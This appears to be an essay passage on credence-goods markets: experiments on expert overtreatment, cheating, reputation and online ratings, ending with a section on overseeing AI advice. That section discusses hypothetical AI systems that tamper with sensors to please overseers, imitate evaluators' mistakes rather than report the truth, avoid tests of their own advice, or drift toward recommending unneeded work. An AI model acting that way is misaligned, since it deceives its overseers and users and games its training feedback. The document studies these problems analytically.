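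Experts followed the diagnosis in 70 percent of cases when it was uncertain, compared with 77 percent when it was certain, and customers accepted treatment in 90 percent of rounds instead of 95. Prices had a larger effect. Experts followed the diagnosis 84 percent of the time when the cheap treatment was more profitable, 73 percent when mark-ups were equal, and 64 percent when the expensive treatment was more profitable. The compensation rule helps to explain this order, because the expensive treatment never failed, so experts who chose it never had to pay compensation.

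A perfect diagnosis cost 10 points, less than it added to the combined payoff of expert and customer. Experts who could choose their accuracy bought a perfect diagnosis only 14 percent of the time. They bought no accuracy 18 percent of the time, which made their diagnosis no better than a coin toss. Experts who had shown more concern for others in an earlier test tended to buy more accuracy. Customers never saw how much accuracy the expert had bought, so a careless expert risked only an occasional compensation payment.

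When diagnosis is uncertain, an expert who overtreats can have a better track record than an honest one, whereas with perfect diagnosis their records look the same. Suppose 40 percent of problems are serious, and an honest expert always follows a diagnosis that is right 70 percent of the time. He will leave 12 percent of his customers with an unsolved problem, while an expert who always sells the expensive treatment will cure everyone. If a customer thinks an expert is equally likely to be either type and then hears that he has cured ten customers in a row, Bayes' rule puts the odds at about 3.6 to 1 that he overtreats. If she simply prefers the expert with more cures, she will choose the one who overtreats. The experiment did not test this, because Balafoutas and colleagues kept partners anonymous and shuffled them every round.

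Experts also differ in skill, which customers may be unable to observe. Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025), in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*, model a market in which some experts always diagnose correctly and others sometimes fail. The market can work efficiently, but it can also end up with every expert selling the same treatment to everyone. Having more skilled experts then makes no difference, because nobody uses the diagnosis. In the model, certificates that reveal who is skilled can raise efficiency and never reduce it.

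Liu and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment by Schneider and Bizer in which experts differed in skill and could choose how much effort to put into diagnosing a problem. A larger share of skilled experts made the market more efficient when prices were fixed, but left efficiency unchanged or reduced it when experts competed on price. As in the experiment by Mimra and colleagues, price competition seems to have removed much of the reward for doing the job well.

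### Lies that leave no evidence

Another way to study hidden cheating is to let people choose how easily others can catch them. In Tergiman and Villeval's *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2021), one participant played a project manager who looked at three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. The manager told an investor, truthfully or not, how many stars there were, and the investor decided whether to invest. The computer then revealed one card at random, and the investment succeeded if that card had a star.

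If a manager with no stars claims three, the card will always expose the lie. If he has one star and claims three, the investor will catch him two times in three. But if he claims two stars, no single card can prove that he lied, because a hand with two stars also contains a blank. Managers who wanted to lie could therefore avoid any risk of being caught by claiming two stars instead of three.

Over 92 percent of managers lied at least once. When managers had a new investor every round, up to 97 percent of those who lied told lies that a card could expose. When each manager kept the same investor throughout, the riskiest lies almost disappeared, because investors often stopped investing with managers they had caught. Reputation had no discernible effect on how often managers told deniable lies, and managers who told only deniable lies earned more as a result.

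This is the clearest laboratory evidence here that reputation can change the form of cheating without ending it. It fits the calculation in which each kind of cheating has its own probability of discovery, *q*. Managers gave up the lies with a high *q* and kept those with a *q* of zero in any single round.

Even these lies left some evidence over time. An investment succeeds two times in three if the manager has two stars, but only one time in three if he has one, so an investor who kept count for long enough could notice the difference. To remove this last source of evidence, researchers would have to hide the cards from investors and pay them only a total at the end of the session. Despite the lies, investors earned more than they did in a version where managers could say nothing.

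## Undercover customers and online ratings, 2010 to 2026

Researchers can know what a customer needs if they create the problem themselves or have it diagnosed beforehand. They might loosen a part in a working computer, or choose a patient whose teeth several dentists have already examined. A test customer then takes the problem to ordinary businesses that do not know about the study. Because the researchers know the right remedy, they can count unnecessary repairs, missed faults and false charges that a real customer would not notice. They can also change one detail of the customer's story, such as whether she is likely to come back, and see whether experts treat her differently.

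The problem an undercover customer presents has to be easy to diagnose, because otherwise an honest mistake would look like fraud. In medicine it also has to be harmless. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020) covers only overtreatment by dentists, because a similar study of undertreatment would have left a patient without care he needed. Undercover studies therefore provide more evidence about unnecessary work on simple problems than about neglect of difficult ones.

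### A mechanic who expects the customer to return

The economist Henry Schneider used this method in 2012 to test whether the prospect of repeat business makes mechanics more honest. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments* (2017), the study covered 91 garage visits with a car that had several prepared defects, including a loose battery cable, a low coolant level and a missing taillight. On each visit, the driver asked for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price estimate.

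On some visits, Schneider said he was moving away and had packing boxes in the back of the car to support the story. On others, he gave an address near the garage and said he was looking for a local mechanic to use regularly. If reputation works through future business, he should have received better service when he posed as a potential regular customer.

Mechanics missed at least one of the prepared defects in about 80 percent of visits and recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about 30 percent. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer put the second figure at more than half for the same study, possibly because they count repairs and not visits. The prospect of repeat business made no detectable difference to how many defects the mechanics found, what they recommended or the repair prices they quoted. It changed only the diagnosis fee, which averaged $59.75 for the customer who was leaving town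 and $37.70 for the one who might return.

According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Schneider's explanation is that mechanics competed for repeat business on the part of the service that customers could see. This fits the earlier condition for honesty. A customer is certain to notice a high fee but very unlikely to notice an unnecessary repair, so the promise of repeat business can lower the fee without changing the repairs.

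Carelessness seems a more likely explanation for the missed defects than greed. A garage that overlooks a missing taillight loses the chance to sell one, and the driver may well notice the problem later. The driver paid for an inspection but could not see how thorough it was, and the prospect of his return did not make mechanics look harder.

This is the most direct field test of reputation in a credence goods market, but it is small. If all 91 visits counted toward the comparison, half of them used each story, and mechanics recommended unnecessary repairs to 30 percent of the customers who were leaving, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 19 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a fall from 30 percent to 20 percent.

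The stories may also have differed in more than the chance of repeat business. A mechanic might reasonably charge more to inspect a car that is about to make a long journey. Mechanics may have discounted a stranger's claim that he wanted a regular garage, because it committed him to nothing and they presumably hear such claims often. The experiment tested only the prospect of a relationship, and a customer who has come back every year for a decade might get better treatment than Schneider did.

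### Garages near the motorway

Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, looked for the effect of reputation in the German automobile club ADAC's regular tests of garages, using results for 134 garages between 2006 and 2010. In each test, the club's experts plant five faults in a member's car, such as a loose exhaust or a misaligned headlight. The club then sends the car to a garage for inspection and compares the bill with the work. Rasch and Waibel added data on each garage's location, finances and competitors.

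German tow trucks usually take a car that breaks down on the motorway to the nearest garage. Garages near a motorway should therefore see more drivers who will never return, and have less reason to care what those drivers think. In the main analysis, being within 1.5 kilometers of a motorway raised the probability of overcharging by about 8 percentage points.

That estimate rests on very few cases. Only six of the 134 garages billed for repairs they had not made. Three were among the 38 garages near a motorway and three among the 96 farther away. The unadjusted difference could easily be due to chance, and becomes statistically significant only after adjusting for other characteristics. When Rasch and Waibel added 25 garages belonging to one chain, the effect of location was no longer significant. They had to leave out the garages' finances to do this, so the second result does not refute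 the first, but the evidence for an effect of reputation remains weak.

Their financial data offer another test of the theory. A firm that may not survive the year has less reason to protect its future profits. Three of the six garages that overcharged had more debt than assets, compared with about 12 percent of the rest. Five of the six also had fewer nearby competitors than the median garage. Rasch and Waibel suggest that a garage with many rivals nearby has to be more careful because its customers can get second opinions more cheaply.

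Overcharging was much rarer in these garages than in the laboratory markets, where it often exceeded 60 percent. Schneider also found it in only 3 of the 51 visits where he could check, and it made up about 2 percent of total charges. Billing for a part that was never fitted is fraud, and an inspector could prove it, whereas a mechanic who fits an unneeded part can always say he was being cautious. The risk of prosecution, which was absent in the laboratory, may therefore lead real mechanics to prefer overtreatment.

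### Honest drivers with no reputation to protect

Athens has about 14,000 taxi drivers, so a visitor is unlikely to meet the same one twice, and drivers have almost no personal reputation among their passengers. In a study published in 2013, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer, Sutter and a colleague sent out passengers in groups of three, who took taxis one after another from the same stand to the same destination. The first passenger named the destination in Greek, the second added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same as the second but in English. Each carried a GPS recorder so that the researchers could work out the correct fare for the route the driver took.

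Over 348 rides, drivers took the foreigner and the Greek visitor, who both seemed unfamiliar with the city, on longer routes than the local, by about 5 percent of an average trip. The detours were about the same for both, as would be expected if drivers were exploiting ignorance of the streets. But drivers overcharged 23 percent of the foreigners and only 6 percent of the Greek passengers, who could be expected to know the national tariff. A false charge added about €3 to the fare, while the average detour cost less than €1.

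The higher rate of overcharging for foreigners could reflect drivers' hostility to outsiders as well as foreigners' ignorance of the tariff, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It does show that drivers adjust how they cheat to what the passenger is likely to know. But 77 percent of the foreigners paid the correct fare for their route, even though the driver would have kept any extra money and had no repeat business to lose. Conscience, habit or fear of an inspector must have restrained most of these drivers. Much of the honesty in a good track record can therefore come from motives other than protecting a reputation.

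### When somebody else pays

Customers also have less reason to watch the price if they expect to be reimbursed. Kerschbamer, Sutter and colleagues tested this in 2016 with computer repairs in Austria. They bought identical refurbished computers and disabled one memory module in each, which produced a clear error message. Test customers visited 61 repair shops, about a quarter of those in the country. Some asked for a bill, and others asked for a bill for their insurance.

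Mentioning insurance raised the average price from €70 to €129. University technicians later inspected the computers and compared them with the bills. About a third of the increase came from unnecessary repairs, which occurred only when the customer had mentioned insurance. The other two thirds came from billed working time, which rose by about 30 minutes on average, although replacing the module takes only 10 to 15 minutes. Three shops claimed that the computer could not be repaired.

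In a later experiment with 400 taxi rides in Athens, passengers who said their employer would reimburse them were about 17 percent more likely to pay too much, but drivers did not take them on longer detours. This makes sense because a detour would still waste the passengers' time, while their employer would cover an inflated fare.

In an experiment in China, the economist Fangwen Lu told doctors that a patient was insured or uninsured, and that he would buy his drugs at the hospital or elsewhere. When doctors expected a share of the drug spending, their prescriptions cost 43 percent more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. There was no such difference when they expected no share, which suggests that they were not simply giving insured patients better care.

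Insurance can weaken reputation by hiding the price, which is usually the one thing an expert's customers do know. A driver who pays for her own repair can at least warn others that the garage is expensive. If an insurer pays, she may recommend a garage that billed for an hour of work it never did.

### One patient and 180 dentists

The Swiss study shows how much experts can disagree about a single customer. Gottschalk and colleagues wrote to more than 6,000 people to find a reliable young man with very slight tooth decay. The decay had not gone beyond the enamel, and under Swiss guidelines it needed brushing and a check-up a year later, not a filling. Four reference dentists examined him independently and agreed. He then visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich, showed each the same X-ray and asked what he should do.

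Fifty of the dentists, or 28 percent, recommended between one and six fillings each, naming 13 different teeth in total. Their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550 at the time. A second X-ray after the study showed that the decay had not advanced.

The dentists disagreed about which tooth to name, which suggests that error or excessive caution played some part. Deliberate fraud alone might have produced more agreement, since one tooth had a visible blemish. The reference dentists thought the diagnosis almost effortless, but the patient also had two even slighter spots of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling. The 28 percent figure describes the risk he would have run by choosing a dentist at random, but it may not apply to other patients, because all 180 visits involved his teeth.

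Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists with free time were the most likely to recommend fillings. Each extra day of waiting time for an appointment reduced the probability of such a recommendation by more than a percentage point. This supports Emons's model, in which experts with spare capacity have an incentive to do unnecessary work. Neither the number of dentists nearby nor a practice's general price level made a significant difference. Practices that displayed their price level, as the law requires, recommended fewer unnecessary fillings. Displaying prices probably did not change the diagnosis, so these may be dentists who tend to follow rules.

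In half of the visits, the patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions and was waiting for a reply. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 27 percent of dentists recommended fillings when they knew a second opinion was coming, compared with 29 percent when they did not. The difference could be due to chance.

A similar threat worked in experiments in Chinese hospitals that Gottschalk and colleagues describe. Students complained of flu-like symptoms, and when they showed that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, the share who received a prescription fell from 64 to 39 percent. The students' knowledge applied to any patient with the same symptoms, but the dental patient could not look up whether his own tooth needed a filling, and a dentist who disagreed with the website could say that he had examined the tooth.

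In financial advice, the customer may wait decades for a result, and audits have found worse conduct. In a 2017 study of life insurance in India, agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5 percent of the time and tended to favor products that paid them higher commissions. Test customers who said that another agent had already given them poor advice got better recommendations. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that the new agent may have been avoiding a product the customer had already turned down, rather than trying to seem more competent.

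### What customers gain by informing themselves

Customers can use the internet to avoid a dishonest expert by checking ratings or by diagnosing the problem themselves. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested both methods with laptops whose memory modules they had slightly loosened. The right repair was to push the modules back into place, which needed no spare parts. In a later survey, 28 of 30 shops said the fault was easy or very easy to diagnose.

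In the first experiment, test customers took laptops to 119 shops in five German cities. Each shop had first received an email with one of five messages about the problem. One website listed two possible causes for the laptop's warning beeps, the memory and the more expensive main board, so a real customer could easily have guessed wrong.

| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | €38 |
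| It may be the memory (correct) | €45 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| It may be the main board (wrong) | €67, leaving out one bill of €450 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

The wrong guess and the high price limit raised customers' bills, although neither should have made the repair take longer. The correct guess and the low limit saved customers no money. A shop that hears a wrong guess can infer that the customer thinks the fault is expensive to fix and will probably accept a bill for it. Shops charged for unrelated work in 22 percent of these cases, compared with 7 percent of the others. Since a customer cannot know whether her guess is right, Kerschbamer and colleagues advise her to keep it to herself.

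In a 2019 study, repair prices were about 40 percent higher when customers asked for a broken device to be fixed than when they asked for the specific part to be replaced. Knowing exactly what is wrong therefore saves customers a good deal, though partial knowledge may leave them worse off than none. Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2017), in *Repairing the Damage*, found that the prices garages quote by telephone also depend on how well informed the caller seems.

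### What star ratings reveal about hidden cheating

Online reviews give customers far more information about sellers than the earlier models assumed. In *Reputation Failure*, Arbel (2020) disputes what he describes as a widespread belief that reviews can increasingly replace consumer regulation. He argues that reviews are a public good. Writing one takes time and mostly benefits strangers, so people may write too few. Reviewers of credence goods also often cannot tell what the expert did wrong.

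Kerschbamer and colleagues tested whether ratings are informative even though reviewers can hardly know what their own repairs should have involved. In 2017 they sent the same kind of laptop to the 58 repair shops in Berlin that had at least three reviews on Yelp or Google. All of the shops fixed it. Those with below-median ratings charged an average of €59.52, and those with above-median ratings charged €43.48, so customers could have saved about €16 by choosing a better-rated shop.

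The result was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test. But the researchers had predicted it from the first experiment, in which shops with more negative reviews also charged more. Those shops raised their prices the most when the customer guessed wrong or named a high limit, which suggests they were exploiting customers' ignorance and not just covering higher costs.

To find out what reviewers were judging, two assistants read about 3,000 reviews of the Berlin shops. The main attractions were friendly staff, competence, a low price, a successful repair and speed, and each appeared in roughly a fifth to a third of the reviews. Specific complaints were much rarer, at 3 to 5 percent each. Unfriendliness and failed repairs affected star ratings most, and comments about price affected them less. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that customers rate what they can see, and that shops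 that do well on this also tend to be more honest about what customers can't see.

One Berlin shop diagnosed a hairline crack in a laptop's main board and charged €199 to solder it, though the only fault was a loose memory module. A real customer would have got back a working computer, perhaps quickly and from a pleasant technician, and could honestly have given the shop five stars. She could have complained about the price only if she had known that €199 was too much for an unfamiliar repair.

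The study measured honesty only by price, which customers can see. This makes computer repair a relatively favorable case for ratings. Many people bring in similar faults, so a shop may become known as expensive even if nobody detects a false diagnosis. Ratings would probably be less useful for the Swiss dental patient. He could have compared the price of a filling at several practices, but he could not have learned from other patients' reviews whether he needed one.

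The link between friendliness and honesty could also weaken if customers relied on it. Being friendly is easy for a dishonest shop, and certainly easier than giving up €199 repairs. Something similar already happens with fake reviews. Yelp separates the reviews it considers trustworthy from those it does not recommend. Shops with more positive reviews that Yelp considered trustworthy charged less, while shops with more positive reviews that it did not recommend charged more, so a customer who counted all the positive reviews together would have lost much of the useful information.

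Consumers' Checkbook, an American nonprofit, rated more than 2,000 garages by surveying customers, and used undercover shoppers to collect over 10,000 prices. Its guide *How to Find a Good Auto Repair Shop* reports that low-priced garages were more likely than high-priced ones to get high marks from customers. At the cheapest garages, an average of 86 percent of customers gave the top rating for doing the work properly on the first try. This fits the Berlin result, although customers who have paid little may also rate more generously.

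"Properly on the first try" usually means the customer did not have to come back. Consumer Reports (2012) surveyed 5,400 car owners about recent repairs, and about three quarters were very or completely satisfied. Of the rest, 38 percent cited high prices, and others complained of return visits, rudeness and delays. If Schneider's garages were at all typical, many of the satisfied owners had paid for work they didn't need or driven away with a fault the mechanic had missed. People who rate an AI system's answers can likewise judge the tone and speed more easily than the quality of the advice.

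### Satisfied patients

Doctors' ratings seem to be an even weaker guide to hidden quality than those of repair shops. In 2018 the urologist Timothy Daskivich and colleagues compared the ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with their hospital's measures of performance, which included readmissions, cost and adherence to guidelines against unnecessary care. They found no significant relationship on any website. Depending on the website, between 5 and 32 percent of the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance.

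The sample was small and came from one hospital, where the worst doctors may not have been very bad. The hospital's measures are also imperfect, since a surgeon who accepts difficult cases can expect more readmissions. The ratings may still have been accurate about things patients care about, such as whether a doctor listens, but they could not help anyone find a doctor who avoided unnecessary tests.

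*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of nearly 52,000 American adults, who rated how well their doctors listened, explained things and treated them. The most satisfied quarter went on to spend about 9 percent more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12 percent higher odds of a hospital stay. Among the roughly 36,000 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied were 26 percent more likely than the least satisfied to die during follow-up. These figures account for differences in age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care.

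The study does not show that satisfaction, or the care that produced it, caused the extra deaths. One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to the drugs, tests and operations they ask for, some of which do harm, much as Californian garages kept their customers by passing dirty cars. But unneeded care would have to be very dangerous to raise the death rate by a quarter. Seriously ill people also see their doctors more often and may come to appreciate them more, and a survey records only part of what a doctor knows about how ill they are.

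When Fenton and colleagues excluded the sickest patients, the association became stronger, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. Illness that the survey missed could still explain the association. The study measured satisfaction with a year of care in general, so it doesn't show whether the patients who got unnecessary treatment were the ones who liked their doctors. The finding about spending is more convincing than the one about deaths, and it is enough to make satisfaction a poor guide to overtreatment.

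### Publishing the results of audits

The German automobile club publishes a report on each garage it tests, stating how many of the planted faults the garage found and fixed and whether it billed only for the work it did. Drivers can learn things from these reports that none of the garage's customers could have told them, because the reports do not depend on a customer noticing that she has been cheated.

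How well the tests detect overcharging depends on how often the club repeats them, because it sends at most one car to each garage each time. Suppose a garage overcharges one customer in ten and cannot recognize a test. It has a 90 percent chance of passing a single test and about a 35 percent chance of passing all of ten tests.

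## AI advice with late, scattered or unseen results, 2020 to 2026

Writers on AI safety came to the problem of the uninformed customer by asking how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2020 two of them, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, looked for an answer in economics.

Principal-agent theory studies how a principal can get an agent to act in the principal's interest without watching everything the agent does. An agent who is hard to monitor can usually get something extra, such as higher pay or easier work, which economists call an agency rent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people want, and gradually gain influence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this would require far larger agency rents than economists find in their models.

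Carlier and Davidson concluded that the models could not settle the question. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, imagined a principal who pays for lower carbon dioxide levels without knowing that one way of lowering them would kill everybody. Theorists rarely model such cases, he thought, perhaps because the outcome is so easy to foresee.

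Most models of credence goods assume that the customer knows the possible treatments and what each costs the expert. But someone who asks an AI system for a thirty-year plan may not be able to list the options, let alone estimate what each costs to provide.

Carlier and Davidson expected rents to grow as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. They also thought competition might limit rents, since it is easy to run many copies of an AI system. There is some reason to doubt this, because competition in the laboratory markets lowered prices without making sellers treat customers properly.

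### Results that only look good

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video its overseers like best. The overseers cannot follow the actions. Some sequences keep a thief out, but others let him take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, and the overseers would like that video just as much.

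The vault's overseers can't see what the system did or how it turned out, so they are much like the shopper buying organic carrots. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled all of them.

Christiano and colleagues propose asking the system, because it must represent the tampering in some form to predict what a tampered camera will show. The overseers could train an added component, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, by rewarding it for correct answers in simple cases where they are sure of the truth.

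Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" reports what is in the system's own picture of the vault. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people cannot tell what happened, which is when the overseers most need to know. If the overseers mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

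As with the overtreating mechanic, a perfect record leaves the odds where they started.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that better feedback alone cannot guarantee a solution. They draw the training process as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. People can give feedback only on what they observe, so no arrow runs directly from a hidden fact to the reward. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so people cannot reward the system for being right about it, even if it can infer the answer from the other measurements.

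Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system rates most probable. They prove two results about systems that perform as well as possible under all conditions. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, all of these systems will reproduce the evaluators' judgment instead of giving their own. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that selects only for performance may still produce a system that imitates them.

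Their example of the second result is an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Even if all her labels are right, a system trained on them may have learned either to recognize correct code or to predict what she would call correct. The two would give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for her to find, so she can't tell which one the system learned.

The second theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. It does not cover training methods that favor honest systems or that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and AI systems describe the world with the same set of variables, which may make the problem look easier than it is.

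### Clients who cannot tell that the work has failed

Some researchers hope AI systems can take over much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) argues that the main obstacle is the client's ignorance. The post begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink.

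A client like this has trouble choosing an expert, because it takes some expertise to tell a real one from someone who is confident but incompetent. She may also misunderstand an honest expert. Most seriously, she may not notice that the work has failed. The usual remedy for bad work is to find the problem and fix it, but Wentworth points out that this cannot begin if nobody can see that there is a problem.

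In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague inspects its internal workings and finds no attempt to deceive, so the boss trusts the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. Liability and equal mark-up prices remove an expert's reason to cheat, so they would not help here, where nobody is cheating.

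Wentworth advises the client to learn more about the subject, since even a partial understanding makes her more likely to notice a failure.

A reviewer replies under the post that checking an idea is easier than producing one, so a client can recognize a good solution she could never have invented. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, marketplaces of ideas would not work at all, and a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone. But the reviewer shares one of Wentworth's fears, that a reckless laboratory might ask its own AI system for a safety plan and simply carry it out.

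The AI researcher Jan Leike makes the same point about code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding the bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily check whether a possible bug pointed out by an AI system is real. Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that he and Christiano disagree about delegating work to AI systems largely because they disagree about how easy checking is. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks it is generally easy.

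*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* rests on a single counterexample from computer science. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. In the comments, which are more useful than the post, one reader answers that a client never has to judge arbitrary programs, because she can send back any that she cannot follow. The same commenter adds that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. An opponent objects that reviewing is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. The commenter accepts this, but says that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

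The honesty condition partly supports the commenter, since a patient seller may stay honest even if customers rarely catch cheating. But the condition relies on the expert's fear of losing business, which doesn't prevent honest mistakes like the one in Wentworth's example.

The opponent's best argument is that people would rarely notice when checking fails, so remembering few such failures proves little. The commenter suggests looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as a contest for writing harmful code that looks innocent. In the entries the commenter had examined, lay readers could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

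So the reply to Wentworth is strongest when a critic can demonstrate a flaw, for example by showing that a bug crashes the program or that a forged invoice contradicts the bank statement. It is much weaker when the critic can only offer another opinion. If one AI system recommends a pension plan and another calls it too risky, the client still has to decide which one to believe.

People hire doctors and financial advisers whose work they cannot check and whose interests differ from their own. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, show that delegating a particular kind of decision to an imperfectly aligned AI system can be rational if the system is accurate enough or can do things its user can't. Delegating every possible decision to it would require nearly perfect alignment. Their calculation starts from the user's belief about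 the system's accuracy. In one of their examples, a bet on rain, the user could base that belief on past forecasts, because she finds out the next day whether each was right. With other kinds of advice, she may have no comparable record to use.

### Late results: a pension plan

A woman of 35 asks an AI system in 2026 how to save for her retirement, and it recommends putting all her savings into one fund of company shares until she is 65. She will find out in 2056 how much the plan has earned. By then the developer will have replaced the system many times and may no longer exist.

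Thirty years is too long for reputation to restrain most sellers. By the delay condition derived earlier, even a seller who values next year's dollar at 95 cents would cheat if cheating raised profit by more than about 27 percent over honest advice. The calculation also assumes that the seller will still be in business after thirty years and have customers to lose.

If the plan turns out badly, customers in 2056 might blame the company. But by then the company would have replaced the system that produced the plan many times, so the result would be evidence about the current system only to the extent that the two are alike.

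Users will form an opinion of an AI system long before the results of its advice are known. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with repeated chatbot sessions, participants found the chatbot more useful and took more of its advice as the sessions went on. Both increases were small and may have been justified. But a saver's growing confidence in her adviser cannot yet be based on how her pension turns out.

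Developers have the same problem in training. They improve an AI system by rewarding good answers, but they can't wait until 2056 to find out which answers were good, so they have to reward those that look good to an evaluator today. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, uses the example of a long public policy report as work that people struggle to evaluate this way. A policy plan is even harder to judge than a pension because a government that raises the retirement age, for example, does so once, in one country, while many other things are changing.

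An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests a way to avoid judging distant results directly. A person would evaluate only the next 24 hours of her life, including whether she would trust the person she will be at the end of them. That later self would then judge the following day, and so on. The saver could similarly check every year that the fund still exists, that its fees match those in the system's advice and that she can still move her money. This would expose hidden charges and theft, but not a mistaken forecast of share prices over thirty years.

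### Scattered results: a painkiller

Anti-inflammatory painkillers sometimes cause stomach bleeding. Suppose an AI system advises people with sore knees to take one every day, and this raises the share who have a serious bleed within a year from 1.0 to 1.2 percent (the numbers are invented). The harm is obvious and appears fairly soon, but it is still very hard to trace to the advice.

Of every 1,000 people who follow the advice, 988 have no bleed and may well recommend the system to their friends. The other 12 have one, but 10 of them would have had one anyway. A patient who blames the system is therefore wrong five times out of six, and her doctor, who sees only a few such patients, cannot judge much better.

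To detect the harm, somebody has to compare a group that received the advice with a similar group that did not. With *n* people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the two observed rates vary, with a standard error of

√[(0.010 × 0.990 + 0.012 × 0.988)/*n*], or about 0.1475/√*n*.

By the usual convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference that does not exist. The observed difference then has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short about half the time. To find the harm 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.80 in total. The true difference here is 0.002, so

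0.002 = 2.80 × 0.1475/√*n*,

which gives an *n* of about 43,000. The study needs that many people in each group, or about 86,000 altogether.

| People in each group | Expected bleeds without the advice | Expected bleeds with it | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 120 | 27% |
| 43,000 | 430 | 516 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 99% |

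A study with 1,000 people in each group is nearly useless, because it would show a significant difference 5 percent of the time even if the advice were harmless. The number of people needed also rises steeply as the harm gets smaller. If the advice raised the risk to only 1.1 percent, each group would need about 163,000 people.

The total harm can still be large. If a million people follow the advice, about 2,000 will have a bleed they would otherwise have avoided.

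### Unseen results: a crack in the wall

A homeowner sends an AI system a photograph of a crack in her wall. The system tells her that the foundations are moving and that she should have them strengthened. She pays for the work and the house stands. It might have stood anyway, so, like the driver with the new radiator, she can't tell whether the work was needed.

*Reputation without a Control Group* (2026), by Lashkery and Lukyanov, models warnings like this one, though it concerns technical advisers in general rather than AI systems in particular. An adviser warns an engineer that a project is difficult. The engineer can adapt a familiar design, which fails if the warning was right and succeeds if it was wrong, or buy an expensive, fully supported solution, which succeeds either way. A failed project therefore counts in the adviser's favor, but success with the supported solution gives no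 evidence of whether she was right.

The engineer learns less about the adviser as her trust grows. Suppose that the finished project is worth 100, the familiar design costs 20 and the supported solution costs 80. The supported solution is the better choice if the adviser's warning against the familiar design has more than a 60 percent chance of being right. If good advisers' warnings are right 80 percent of the time and poor advisers' only 50 percent, she will buy the supported solution once she thinks the adviser has more than a one in three chance of being good. She can then no longer tell from her projects' results whether the warnings were justified.

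In the model, an outside review occasionally assesses a warning after the supported solution has been used. Such reviews eventually expose a poor adviser, but that can take a long time. If reviewers checked one project in fifty, and each review was as informative as a trial of the familiar design, it would take about 500 projects to learn as much as ten trials would show.

Lashkery and Lukyanov also find that an adviser whose reputation has just improved can gain by holding back a project. Engineers learn the familiar design by watching their predecessors use it. If a project is held back, the next engineer would have to work out the design again, so she buys the supported solution instead and the adviser avoids another test. Their numerical example proves that this can happen but doesn't show that it is common. A similar loss of skill could occur without anyone intending it. People who always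 follow an AI system's advice may forget how to do the job the ordinary way, which was the easiest way to test the advice.

Hidden results also bias the feedback that developers do receive. If the system says that a crack is harmless and the wall then moves, the homeowner will complain. If it recommends unnecessary work, she will probably thank it. A developer who trains the system on this feedback will push it toward recommending unnecessary work, whether or not anybody earns a commission.

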